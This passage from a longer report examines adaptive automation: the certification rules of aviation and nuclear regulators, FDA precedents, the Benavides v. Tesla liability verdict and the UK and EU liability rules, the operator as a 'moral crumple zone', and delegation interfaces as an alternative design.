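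Announcing the change beforehand would help more. Prinzel reproduces Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, in which the computer at the sixth level gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. The pilot might hear "altitude hold in five seconds" and either let it happen or press a button. This suits most operators, who prefer to make changes themselves, and it removes the surprise. But the pilot must give the message some attention, and in an emergency five seconds may be too long to wait.

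Others suggest that adaptive systems should have the manners of a good crew member. When pilots exchange control, one says "you have control" and the other confirms it, so that both know who is flying. An adaptive system could follow the same convention, and could wait for a pause in the conversation before interrupting. O'Hara and Higgins write in their summary that adaptive systems are more effective when they follow crew-like rules of etiquette, but in the body of the report they find no agreed model of what makes a human team work well, and say it may be premature to define human-machine teams in terms of human ones. It therefore seems safer to borrow individual manners, such as confirming a handover, than a whole theory of teamwork.

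The crew-member analogy also leads to conflicting requirements. Feigh and colleagues want adaptive systems to resemble skilled assistants who help unobtrusively, but an aid that is too unobtrusive becomes what Woods called "silent". The problem is worse with two pilots, because moving a task from one pilot to the machine also changes what the other pilot needs to check. Prinzel cites Wiener's observations that automation had already made it harder for one pilot to see what the other was doing.

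USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, wants displays to show the system's current and upcoming actions. The most ambitious proposal is to show its reasons as well. The small display in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a simple version of this. Pilots found it useful, but only eight tested it, and their opinions are weaker evidence than a drop in configuration errors would be. Showing this much information can also raise workload, which the system is meant to reduce.

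How much a display can explain depends on what triggered the automation. If it reads "Altitude hold on: attack run started", the pilot can check the reason. "Altitude hold on: workload high" gives only a conclusion, and if a neural network drew it from brain and heart signals, as in Wilson and Russell's experiment, neither the pilot nor the designer may be able to explain it much further. Showing the workload estimate on a gauge would help the pilot anticipate the change but would also give an overloaded pilot one more instrument to watch.

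Designers could avoid most of this unpredictability by choosing triggers the crew can already see, such as traffic density or mission phase, but the automation would then no longer adapt to individual operators. The pilots in Dorneich's study were comfortable with rules that simple.

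## What stands in the way of certification?

Pilots prefer automation they can follow, and civil aviation law requires it. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe, that the design meets a long list of rules. The two rules that matter most for adaptive automation cover what the crew can understand and control, and how often equipment may fail.

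### Knowing what the system is doing and why

eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* gives the current US rule. The behaviour of cockpit equipment, so far as it matters to the crew's work, must be "predictable and unambiguous" and "designed to enable the flightcrew to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes the European counterpart, CS 25.1302, which has the same wording here apart from spelling.

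A system can change its behavior and still be predictable. Under the FAA's guidance in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), a trained crew should know what the system is doing and why, and have enough information about what it will do when they act or the situation changes. They don't have to know its internal logic. A function that engaged at 10,000 feet in every descent could meet this standard easily, but one that engaged when a hidden workload estimate passed 70 would have trouble, because the crew couldn't easily tell why it had engaged.

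The guidance even allows for some changes that nobody commanded. It calls for enough indication to make the crew aware of them and for continuous display of the current mode. It exempts systems that need little or no interaction with the crew, such as engine controls, from the requirements on predictability and intervention. Adaptive automation would hardly qualify for that exemption, because it hands tasks back to the crew.

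Manufacturers must provide evidence for even the mildest kind of adaptation, in which only the display changes. If a display automatically hides information in an emergency, the manufacturer must show that the crew still gets what it needs. For new ways of managing displays, the FAA does not accept analysis alone and recommends simulator or flight tests. EASA notes that authorities used to accept designs known to contribute to errors on the grounds that training would make up for them, but it now considers this often inappropriate.

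These rules are too recent to explain most of the record. The European version dates from 2007 and the US one from 2013, when the FAA adopted it partly to remove differences from Europe, according to the Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. By then adaptive automation was more than thirty years old. The rules are also for civil airliners, while the Pilot's Associate and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate were military projects, and the armed forces approve their own aircraft.

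### How often it may fail

The second rule, section 25.1309, is older, though the FAA revised it in August 2024 in a set of changes published in Federal Register (2024). The accompanying guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), allows a failure to be more frequent the less harm it does:

| Severity of the failure | Effect on the crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
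| Minor | Slight increase in workload | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant increase in workload | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Workload so high that the crew can't be relied on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacitation, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. (The 2024 guidance also carries out an instruction from Congress, in a law passed after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.)

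The FAA's severity scale is awkward for adaptive automation because it rates failures partly by their effect on workload. If an adaptive aid fails at peak workload, its tasks fall to people who are already overloaded, which is very close to the scale's description of a hazardous failure.

Suppose the aid can fail without anyone noticing, and the crew needs it once, at the end of a ten-hour flight. If it fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it has failed by the time the crew needs it is 1 in 10,000 per flight. Averaged over ten hours, that is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, a hundred times the rate allowed for a hazardous failure. The risk is this high even though the crew is overloaded only once in the flight, because the aid can fail at any time before then.

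The manufacturer can avoid this by showing that the crew can fly the aircraft safely without the aid. Another rule already requires proof that the minimum crew can handle the workload. Losing the aid would then be a minor failure or, at worst, a major one. But this makes adaptive aids harder to certify when the crew needs them more.

A detector can also give wrong estimates when nothing has broken. The hypothetical detector in the section on sensing gave about three false alerts an hour. If the FAA counted each as a failure, that rate would be 3,000 times the limit for even minor failures. Waiting for two alerts in a row before acting would still leave the rate at 150 times the limit, even if the errors were independent. So the system could be certified only if a needless change in automation had no effect on safety.

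Strictly, the rule's numbers apply to failures, and a false alert from working equipment is closer to a design limitation. The FAA acknowledges that methods developed for simple systems may not adequately cover complex ones, so it also relies on "development assurance", which means checking how the manufacturer specified, built and tested the system. Someone must still show that the false alerts are harmless.

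### Sixteen configurations, 240 transitions

In a cockpit where either the pilot or the machine can do each of four tasks (holding altitude, navigating, managing fuel and handling routine radio messages), the tasks can be divided in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. The system could switch from each of these configurations to any of the other 15, which makes 16 × 15 = 240 transitions. A fifth task would raise the number of transitions to 992.

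Each transition could happen in any of eight phases of flight, which makes 1,920 cases. In each case the aircraft could be working normally or have any one of five equipment failures, which brings the total to 11,520. If each case took ten minutes, one crew would need 1,920 hours in the simulator. Ten crews, each flying every case, would need 19,200 hours, which is more than two years of running the simulator day and night.

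No authority would demand that every combination be tested. Ordinary autopilots also have too many, so the manufacturer and the authority agree on which parts of the design need extra scrutiny. The FAA bases this on how novel and complex a feature is and how closely it is connected with other systems. Adaptive automation is likely to rank high on all three. One of the FAA's tests of novelty is whether the design introduces new uses for existing systems that change the crew's tasks or responsibilities, and adaptive automation is meant to change the crew's tasks. The first applicant will also lack past certification experience with such systems, which counts when choosing how to demonstrate compliance.

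Designers can cut the number of cases by giving up some flexibility:

| Design | Configurations | Transitions | Cases with 8 phases and 6 equipment states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination, any number of tasks change at once | 16 | 240 | 11,520 |
| Any combination, one task changes at a time | 16 | 64 | 3,072 |
| Tasks always change in the same order | 5 | 8 | 384 |
| Two preset configurations | 2 | 2 | 96 |

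In the third design, the machine might always take the radio messages first, then the fuel, the navigation and finally the altitude, and return them in reverse order. A crew could learn this order in an afternoon, but a pilot struggling only with the altitude would have to give up the other three tasks first. With two presets, one crew could go through every case in 16 hours, but the system would be little more than an autopilot with an automatic switch. Banning changes in some phases, such as the last minutes before landing, would further reduce the number of cases.

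The table counts the changes but leaves out their triggers, which greatly affect how hard a system is to certify. Testers can reproduce a mission event or a traffic level as often as they like. To test a workload trigger, they have to overload real pilots, including tired and very good ones, and the results may not apply to a pilot they didn't test. If the software needs retuning for each pilot before each flight, the manufacturer must show that the retuning procedure always gives a safe setting, which is harder than showing that one setting is safe.

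### What a nuclear reviewer can check

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews both how a company designed its control room and what it designed. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes) describes the procedure. One manual covers the design process in 12 parts, from operating experience and function allocation through staffing and training to validation and monitoring of operators in service. The other, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020), covers the product, such as the alarms, displays and controls.

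O'Hara and Higgins reproduce the second manual's five guidelines on adaptive automation. Under these guidelines, designers should define in advance what people and machines do in each configuration, partly to limit the number of configurations. Operators should have controls for changing the configuration. If the system can also start a change, it should identify the trigger, notify operators early enough for them to override the change, and confirm that the change has happened.

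A company could follow all five and still not know whether its design would pass. O'Hara and Higgins list three questions that the guidance leaves open:

- how many configurations can operators manage before the system becomes too complex?
- how should designers set the invocation threshold?
- how long should a configuration last, at a minimum, for operators to find the system stable?

In their companion report, Higgins and colleagues checked which of the NRC's review criteria would work for an adaptive system. They found enough guidance on how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures, and on how to validate it in general, but not on configurations and triggers, the two things that make a system adaptive.

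The criteria for function allocation have a similar gap. The NRC asks for the technical basis of each decision and gives examples, such as automating a task because it requires a very fast response or very precise control, or leaving one to people because it requires judgment. Most of these reasons don't change from hour to hour, so they don't justify moving a task back and forth between people and automation. The last step in a flow chart from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, is to decide whether the level of automation should be static or dynamic. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the paper that presented the chart gave no specific guidance on how to choose.

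Other standards are no more precise. The FAA's human factors standard, which is separate from its certification rules, recommends that adaptive automation start when the user "ignores a critical amount of information", without giving the amount. The Pentagon's standard has a single requirement for adaptive automation, a way to reassign tasks between the operator and the system. Researchers give conflicting advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wanted the first adaptive systems to leave decisions about these changes to the operator, by asking permission or allowing a veto, except in emergencies. Steinhauser and colleagues (2009) wanted the system to control the changes, with the operator able to intervene.

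The NRC has since drafted *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2023), which describes how to fit the review to the plant but was not yet an official position. For advanced reactors, the NRC included a section on function allocation methods for decisions about automation, which at least partly addresses one of the gaps. Researchers were still revising the basis for function allocation in September 2025, when a conference published *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance for Nuclear* (2025). The subject is pressing because vendors are proposing reactors with fully digital control rooms, and the NRC expects more automation of safety functions.

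Even without regulatory guidance, reviewers can judge an unusual design on its own evidence, and both reports state that they are not such guidance. But the company risks choosing a threshold, building and testing the control room around it, and then learning that the reviewer wants a different one or a justification that nobody knows how to give.

### Medicine has something to measure against

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to work out how to approve machines that adjust themselves because manufacturers kept submitting them. In 2023 it issued guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices, such as automatic insulin systems. Manufacturers have to consider how the controller behaves in patients who respond very differently to the same dose, what it does when a sensor gives bad data, and how it falls back to a safe state and alerts someone. The FDA also wants them to consider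 the out-of-the-loop problem among the people in charge of the device. This problem was the reason for proposing adaptive automation in aviation, but in these devices it is a hazard that the manufacturer must control.

Closed-loop insulin systems had an advantage over workload-based systems because a laboratory can check a glucose sensor against a blood sample, while workload has no comparable reference measurement. Researchers also understand glucose well enough to simulate it, but they have no equally trusted simulation of an overloaded pilot. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers, so developers could try an algorithm on hundreds of simulated patients before testing it on real ones.

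Early approvals also made later ones easier. In 2019 the FDA authorized an insulin-dosing controller that works with compatible pumps and sensors from different makers. With that decision, it created a new category with set requirements for such controllers, so later ones could follow a simpler route. This route helps little with a device that responds to an overworked nurse or anaesthetist, since its main measurement would come from the clinician.

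### Software that learns

Many of the workload detectors described earlier rely on machine learning, which conflicts with how authorities usually check aviation software. A manufacturer normally writes down each requirement and traces it to the code and to a test. A neural network computes its result from thousands or millions of numbers together, and no single number corresponds to a requirement.

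Aviation authorities have started with software that stops learning before it enters service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety, which is a plan rather than a rule, distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. EASA's 2024 concept paper covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but only if it is trained beforehand. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, written partly to fit the EU's AI Act, and invited comments until February 2026.

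A fixed detector that estimates every pilot's workload in the same way might therefore be certifiable. A system that keeps adapting to its pilot is much harder to certify, because its software changes after the authority has examined it. This is a problem for adaptive automation because the experiments found that individual settings worked better and that detectors drifted from day to day.

Medical device regulation offers a partial answer, because the FDA can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer describes which parts of the software will change, how it will test each new version and what results would be unacceptable. Changes within the plan need no new application. A cockpit system might similarly get approval to adjust its threshold between 60 and 80 for each pilot, if the manufacturer had shown that every value in that range was safe.

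### Arguing from a safety case

If nobody can test every case and the guidance has gaps, a manufacturer can present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. O'Hara and Higgins describe Cahill and Callari's (2015) version for adaptive cockpits. It begins with the concepts behind the system, followed by the case for the particular design, the design itself, and its benefits for operations and safety. Testing starts with early prototypes and finishes with realistic scenarios in a high-fidelity simulator.

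For an altitude hold that engages when the pilot is overloaded, the case might make four claims:

1. The system never hands the altitude back close to the ground.
2. If it takes over when the pilot doesn't need help, the pilot can cancel with one button, and nothing else changes.
3. If the workload estimate fails, the current configuration stays in place and the pilot gets a warning.
4. When the system returns the altitude, pilots notice.

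None of these claims requires the workload estimate to be accurate. If they hold, a poor detector makes the system annoying or useless, but not dangerous, so the manufacturer can leave its weakest evidence out of the safety argument. The first three claims concern the design, and engineers can check them. The fourth is harder, given how often pilots miss mode changes in ordinary autopilots, but testing it in a simulator is much easier than testing 240 transitions with every kind of pilot.

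The same approach could help a nuclear reviewer. Skraaning and Strand (2015), whose work O'Hara and Higgins also discuss, argue that the people validating a control room should weigh all the results together, including the lowest scores as well as the averages. This matters for adaptive automation because a system could help most crews but badly confuse one. Validators would also consider how closely the simulator, the scenarios and the training resembled real work.

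Cahill and Callari describe their method in general terms, without step-by-step procedures, and O'Hara and Higgins want to see it used more before judging it. A safety case can also become paperwork for a conclusion that everybody already believes. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. An adaptive system has no service record, but its makers could be just as convinced that it is safe. A safety case also can't supply missing facts. If nobody knows how long a configuration should last, the argument will depend on experiments that haven't been run.

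### Was anything refused?

No account of the systems described earlier mentions an authority refusing to approve one because it was adaptive. Most of the systems were military or stayed in research, and never reached the approval stage.

The NRC approved the nuclear examples that reached it. In 1997 it certified General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, whose operators choose the level of automation. In 2023 it certified NuScale's design and accepted fewer operators per reactor than its ordinary staffing rules allow. NuScale had planned alarm and display functions that start automatically after a reactor trip, and if these were still in the design, they evidently didn't prevent approval. Authorities have also certified airliners that hold back less urgent alerts during take-off, a simple adaptation triggered by the phase of flight. European rules require new cars to monitor drivers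 for drowsiness, so regulators don't object to monitoring the operator.

The closest case to a regulator refusing adaptive automation is Sedasys, a sedation machine that adapted to the patient rather than the doctor. The FDA rejected it in 2010, then approved it in 2013 with conditions that included having an anaesthesia professional immediately available.

The lack of refusals is weak evidence that certification was easy, though. The FAA encourages manufacturers to discuss new designs before they invest in features that may not comply, and they can share early work on an information-only basis. If an engineer described a workload trigger at such a meeting and came away discouraged, there would be no application and no public refusal. A company could also read the rules, estimate the cost of testing and drop the idea without talking to anyone.

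Certification therefore probably deterred some civil projects, particularly those that relied on estimates of the crew's workload, but nobody has documented a case. It doesn't explain the military record well, and that record includes the most expensive attempts. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate didn't have to satisfy either of the airliner rules, but the Army still didn't put it into service as planned.

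## Who is responsible when the machine changes the division of work?

The armed forces can approve an aircraft by their own rules, but if a helicopter crashes just after its software has moved a task, somebody will still ask whose fault it was. Adaptive automation makes this hard to answer because it separates doing a task from having authority over who does it, and both of these from answering for the result. In the helicopter example, with thresholds of 70 for taking the altitude task and 50 for returning it:

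| What happens | Who holds the altitude | Who decided that | Who answers for it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot flies by hand | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| The pilot switches on altitude hold | Machine | Pilot | Pilot |
| Altitude hold engages because estimated workload passed 70 | Machine | Software | Pilot |
| The altitude task returns because the estimate fell below 50 | Pilot | Software | Pilot |

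The human operator remains responsible however the work is divided. US civil aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. Responsibility and authority belong together because it is fair to hold people to account for a result only if they could have changed it. When software changes the division of work, the pilot is still responsible for an arrangement that he or she didn't choose and may not have noticed.

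"Software" is shorthand here for the engineers who picked the numbers 70 and 50, perhaps years earlier, and the buyer who accepted them. Some of the pilot's authority has passed to these people, who aren't in the helicopter.

### Should the human always have the last word?

Billings and others held that the human must keep final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, accept this as a general principle but argue for exceptions. Without exceptions, a machine that has detected a problem could do nothing when the operator overlooks it, misreads it or runs out of time. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that it is wise to blame operators who had no time to act, just because those operators formally had all the authority.

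They consider two situations on the road. In one, a distracted driver fails to brake when the car ahead brakes hard. In the other, the driver is about to make a mistake by changing lanes while a faster car comes up from behind. In both, the computer could warn the driver or act itself.

For the missing response, let *d* be the chance that the computer recognizes the danger, *n* the chance that it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning. Then

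$$P(\text{accident prevented by warning}) = d \times n \times r$$

$$P(\text{accident prevented by automatic braking}) = d \times n$$

With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, automatic braking prevents 93% of these accidents and a warning prevents 65%. Braking can never do worse than a warning, because *r* can't be more than 1. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the brakes, once applied, always prevent the accident.

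The computer can also detect danger where there is none. This is equally likely whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically, but a needless warning is only annoying, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for more data reduces such errors, and automatic brakes can wait longer than a warning can, since a warning has to leave the driver time to react.

For cases where the driver responds wrongly, Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish "hard" protection, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering, from "soft" protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver override it by steering harder. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer misjudges the traffic.

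In simulator experiments that Inagaki and co-workers published in 2007 and 2008, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Soft protection, which the driver can override, is the obvious compromise.

The argument is strongest where the computer can detect the failure directly. A car can detect whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal. An adaptive cockpit that reacts to high workload takes a task from a pilot who hasn't yet failed at anything, based on an estimate that may be wrong. The formulas also assume that danger is already present, so they leave out how rare danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

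### When a good takeover is bad for the maker

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator has a 5% chance of needing rescue in a given situation, and that a missed rescue means a loss of 100 units and a needless takeover a loss of 1. If the machine never takes over, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If it always takes over, and the takeover always works, the expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so taking over is clearly better.

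The maker may not bear those costs in full, though. It can blame a missed rescue on the operator's mistake, but the machine's action is the obvious cause of a needless takeover. If the maker pays a tenth of the cost of missed rescues and the whole cost of needless takeovers, not taking over costs it 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while taking over costs it 0.95. The maker therefore does better to leave the feature out.

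A machine takeover is worthwhile overall when the chance that the operator needs help exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. It is worthwhile for this maker only when the chance exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. When the chance falls between those values, the maker has a financial reason not to build a takeover function that would do more good than harm. At a 5% chance, the maker's interest matches everyone else's only if the maker bears at least 19% of the cost of missed rescues. How much makers pay depends on the courts.

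### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent verdict concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road. It is not adaptive automation, since the driver switches it on. The case is still relevant because it involved both a failure to intervene and a late handoff to the driver.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph on a road where its cruise control was limited to 45 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

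The pre-trial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), describes what happened in the car. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert, with no cause given. At 62 mph, that left about 150 feet, and McGee was looking at the floor. Six years after the crash, the two sides still disagreed about which functions had been active after he pressed the accelerator. Adaptive automation would make such disputes more common, because its configuration changes more often.

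McGee admitted that driving safely was his job, and Tesla argued that he was the only real cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to a jury, because an injury can have several causes and McGee had also testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision. The plaintiffs' experts blamed the design for making drivers complacent. Tesla allowed Autopilot on roads it wasn't intended for, and its checks on attention were weak. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

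In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In the example above, a maker that bears 33% of the cost of missed rescues would pay 1.65 if the system did not take over and 0.95 if it did, so it should build the feature, and punitive damages strengthen that incentive.

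But this victim was a bystander. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, also from Marquette, reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Averaged over all crashes, the maker's share is probably well below a third.

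The verdict may not last either. Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to reverse it or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

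Florida law tests a design in two ways. Under the first test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Both tests create difficulties for the maker of an adaptive system, because operators who can't predict the automation don't have clear expectations of it, and every other workload threshold is a possible alternative design. If a pilot crashed with an estimated workload of 68, a lawyer could ask why the threshold was 70 and not 65.

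The system's records could also hurt its maker in court. The plaintiffs pointed out that Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse of Autopilot and done little about it. An adaptive system continuously records evidence that its operator is in trouble, so a log showing that workload was high and the system did not help would be hard to explain.

### Handing control back in Britain, and suing in Europe

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers the handover of driving from car to person. It applies to cars that can legally drive themselves while a person, called the "user-in-charge", sits ready at the controls. When that person must take over, the car issues a "transition demand", which starts a set period for taking control.

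*Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) ties responsibility to the handover. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it is driven. This protection ends with the transition period, whether or not the person has taken over, unless the offence results from certain breaches by the vehicle itself. For example, if the car gave the user ten seconds to take over (an invented figure), running a red light after five seconds would not be the user's offence, but running one after fifteen seconds normally would be.

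People who take over in a bad position also get some protection. If an offence results from something the car did before the handover, they are liable only if their driving afterwards fell below what a careful and competent driver would manage in the circumstances. But users who claim the protection must prove that they were in charge at the time and that the transition period hadn't ended, so the car's records matter. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a separate body, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives.

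These rules were not in force when the Act passed, and the government has been aiming to bring them in during the second half of 2027. They give the task and responsibility for it back to the same person, by making the change explicit and allowing time to take over. An adaptive cockpit could return tasks in the same way. The British scheme has no equivalent rule for a machine that takes a task from someone who didn't ask for help.

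The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation rather than crime, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. They must consider whether a product keeps learning after sale, which would matter for a workload detector that keeps adjusting to its pilot.

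Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's carelessness together injure a bystander, the manufacturer's liability to the bystander is not reduced, although it may try to recover some of the money from the careless person. A European court that found a defect in a case like Benavides could therefore make the manufacturer pay all the compensation, rather than 33%. If the injured person was careless, the court can reduce or refuse the award.

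### The operator as crumple zone

Operators often take more than their share of the blame, though makers don't always escape it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, because they absorb the moral and legal impact of an accident and protect the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter system. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that attention went to them, as the last people to touch the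 controls, and away from the designers, managers and regulators who had limited what the operators could see.

She also discusses Air France 447 and the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The Uber case later went the way she feared. Prosecutors decided in 2019 the company was not criminally liable, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, though, because she had been streaming a television show.

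Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often the pattern occurs. After the 737 MAX crashes, attempts to blame the pilots largely failed, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Still, adaptive automation fits the pattern well, because it returns tasks to operators at moments they didn't choose, and whoever is doing the task when something goes wrong is the easiest person to blame.

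### Authorising force

The armed forces limit machine authority most strictly in weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It separates weapons that engage only targets a person has selected from those that can select targets themselves, most of which need a special review by senior officials. Weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks can skip that review if a person supervises them and can step in, an exception that resembles the case Inagaki and Sheridan make.

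An adaptive weapon that began selecting targets when its operator was overloaded would move from the first category to the second during combat, so its designers would presumably have to get it approved as an autonomous weapon from the start. The directive doesn't affect an adaptive altitude hold or radio. Anyone who orders the use of a weapon or operates it must still follow the law of war, whatever mode the weapon is in.

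### Has liability stopped a system?

None of the accounts of the systems described earlier gives liability as the reason a project ended. The claim that liability held adaptive automation back is an inference from the incentives.

The inference is weakest for the military projects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned because he couldn't get out through the escape hatch, the US Supreme Court held that military contractors generally avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas were working on the Pilot's Associate at the time. A contractor that chose the thresholds itself might not qualify for this protection, but the Army could have specified them.

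The argument is more plausible in civil markets, where business groups make it forcefully. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicts that manufacturers will abandon innovative features for fear of huge verdicts. It adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, which the plaintiffs wanted, could make cars stop for threats that don't exist and cause rear-end collisions. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups represent interested parties. The Chamber also cites a 2019 article about automatic braking and drivers' complaints about it both becoming more common, so carmakers evidently kept fitting a feature that sometimes takes over needlessly.

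When liability stops production, companies tend to say so. Cessna stopped making piston-engined light aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It resumed after Congress limited claims over older aircraft in 1994. The accounts of adaptive cockpits, control rooms and medical devices contain no comparable statement from a manufacturer.

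## Is it worth its cost when operators can choose the automation themselves?

Even if no court or regulator objected, a buyer could decide that adaptive automation adds too little to justify its cost. Pilots can already turn much of their automation on and off. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) cites the autopilot as adaptable automation because the pilot can adjust its level at any time. An adaptive system has to improve on this manual control by enough to justify the cost of its extra parts.

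### What the buyer pays for

In the helicopter example, altitude hold itself costs the same whoever engages it. If the pilot does, the designers only have to add a button. If the machine does, the buyer also pays for:

- sensors that measure the pilot's state, and the time it takes to fit them before each flight
- calibration for each pilot, repeated as the signals drift
- integration with radios, warning systems and flight controls, which often come from different companies
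- tests of the triggers and transitions, including the transitions that a wrong estimate sets off
- training, so that pilots can cope with changes they didn't ask for
- upkeep, since a new radio or weapon changes the workload and may make the old threshold wrong

If the trigger is something like traffic density, the first two items disappear and testing gets easier, so much of the extra cost probably comes from trying to measure the operator.

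Published cost figures cover whole programmes. Miller and Dorneich put the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate at nearly $80 million but don't break that down, and separate figures for the items above are hard to find. Even the total wouldn't show whether the associate was worth fitting to the Army's Apaches, because the Army had already spent the $80 million when it had to decide. The relevant cost by then was that of installing and maintaining the system, which none of the accounts gives.

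Miller and Dorneich describe some factors that raise or lower the cost. Users often changed their minds about how they wanted to work with an associate after even a short time with a real one, so a team that designed to their first ideas would have to redo the work. But most programmes built their software around an explicit model of the crew's tasks, which made it cheaper to revise when new equipment or tactics arrived. Many people expected software that learned each user's habits to be especially worthwhile, but as of 2006 nobody had tested whether it was.

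### Calling plays

Two leading figures in adaptive automation also developed its main alternative. Christopher Miller had helped design the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, and Raja Parasuraman had worked on the Catholic University experiments. In 2007 they proposed "delegation interfaces", which let an operator assign tasks to automation much as a manager assigns them to staff.

One way to let operators choose the automation is modeled on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know their parts and fill in the details. With this design, the operator decides each time how much to delegate. Someone supervising four drones might call "watch this road" and let the software choose the aircraft, routes and timing. The same person could also tell one drone to stay north of the river, or steer it by hand.

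In 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and others tested a simple version of this choice in a game where each player supervised up to eight robots trying to capture an opponent's flag. Players could call automated plays, steer robots individually, or do both. They generally did better with both options than when limited to one.

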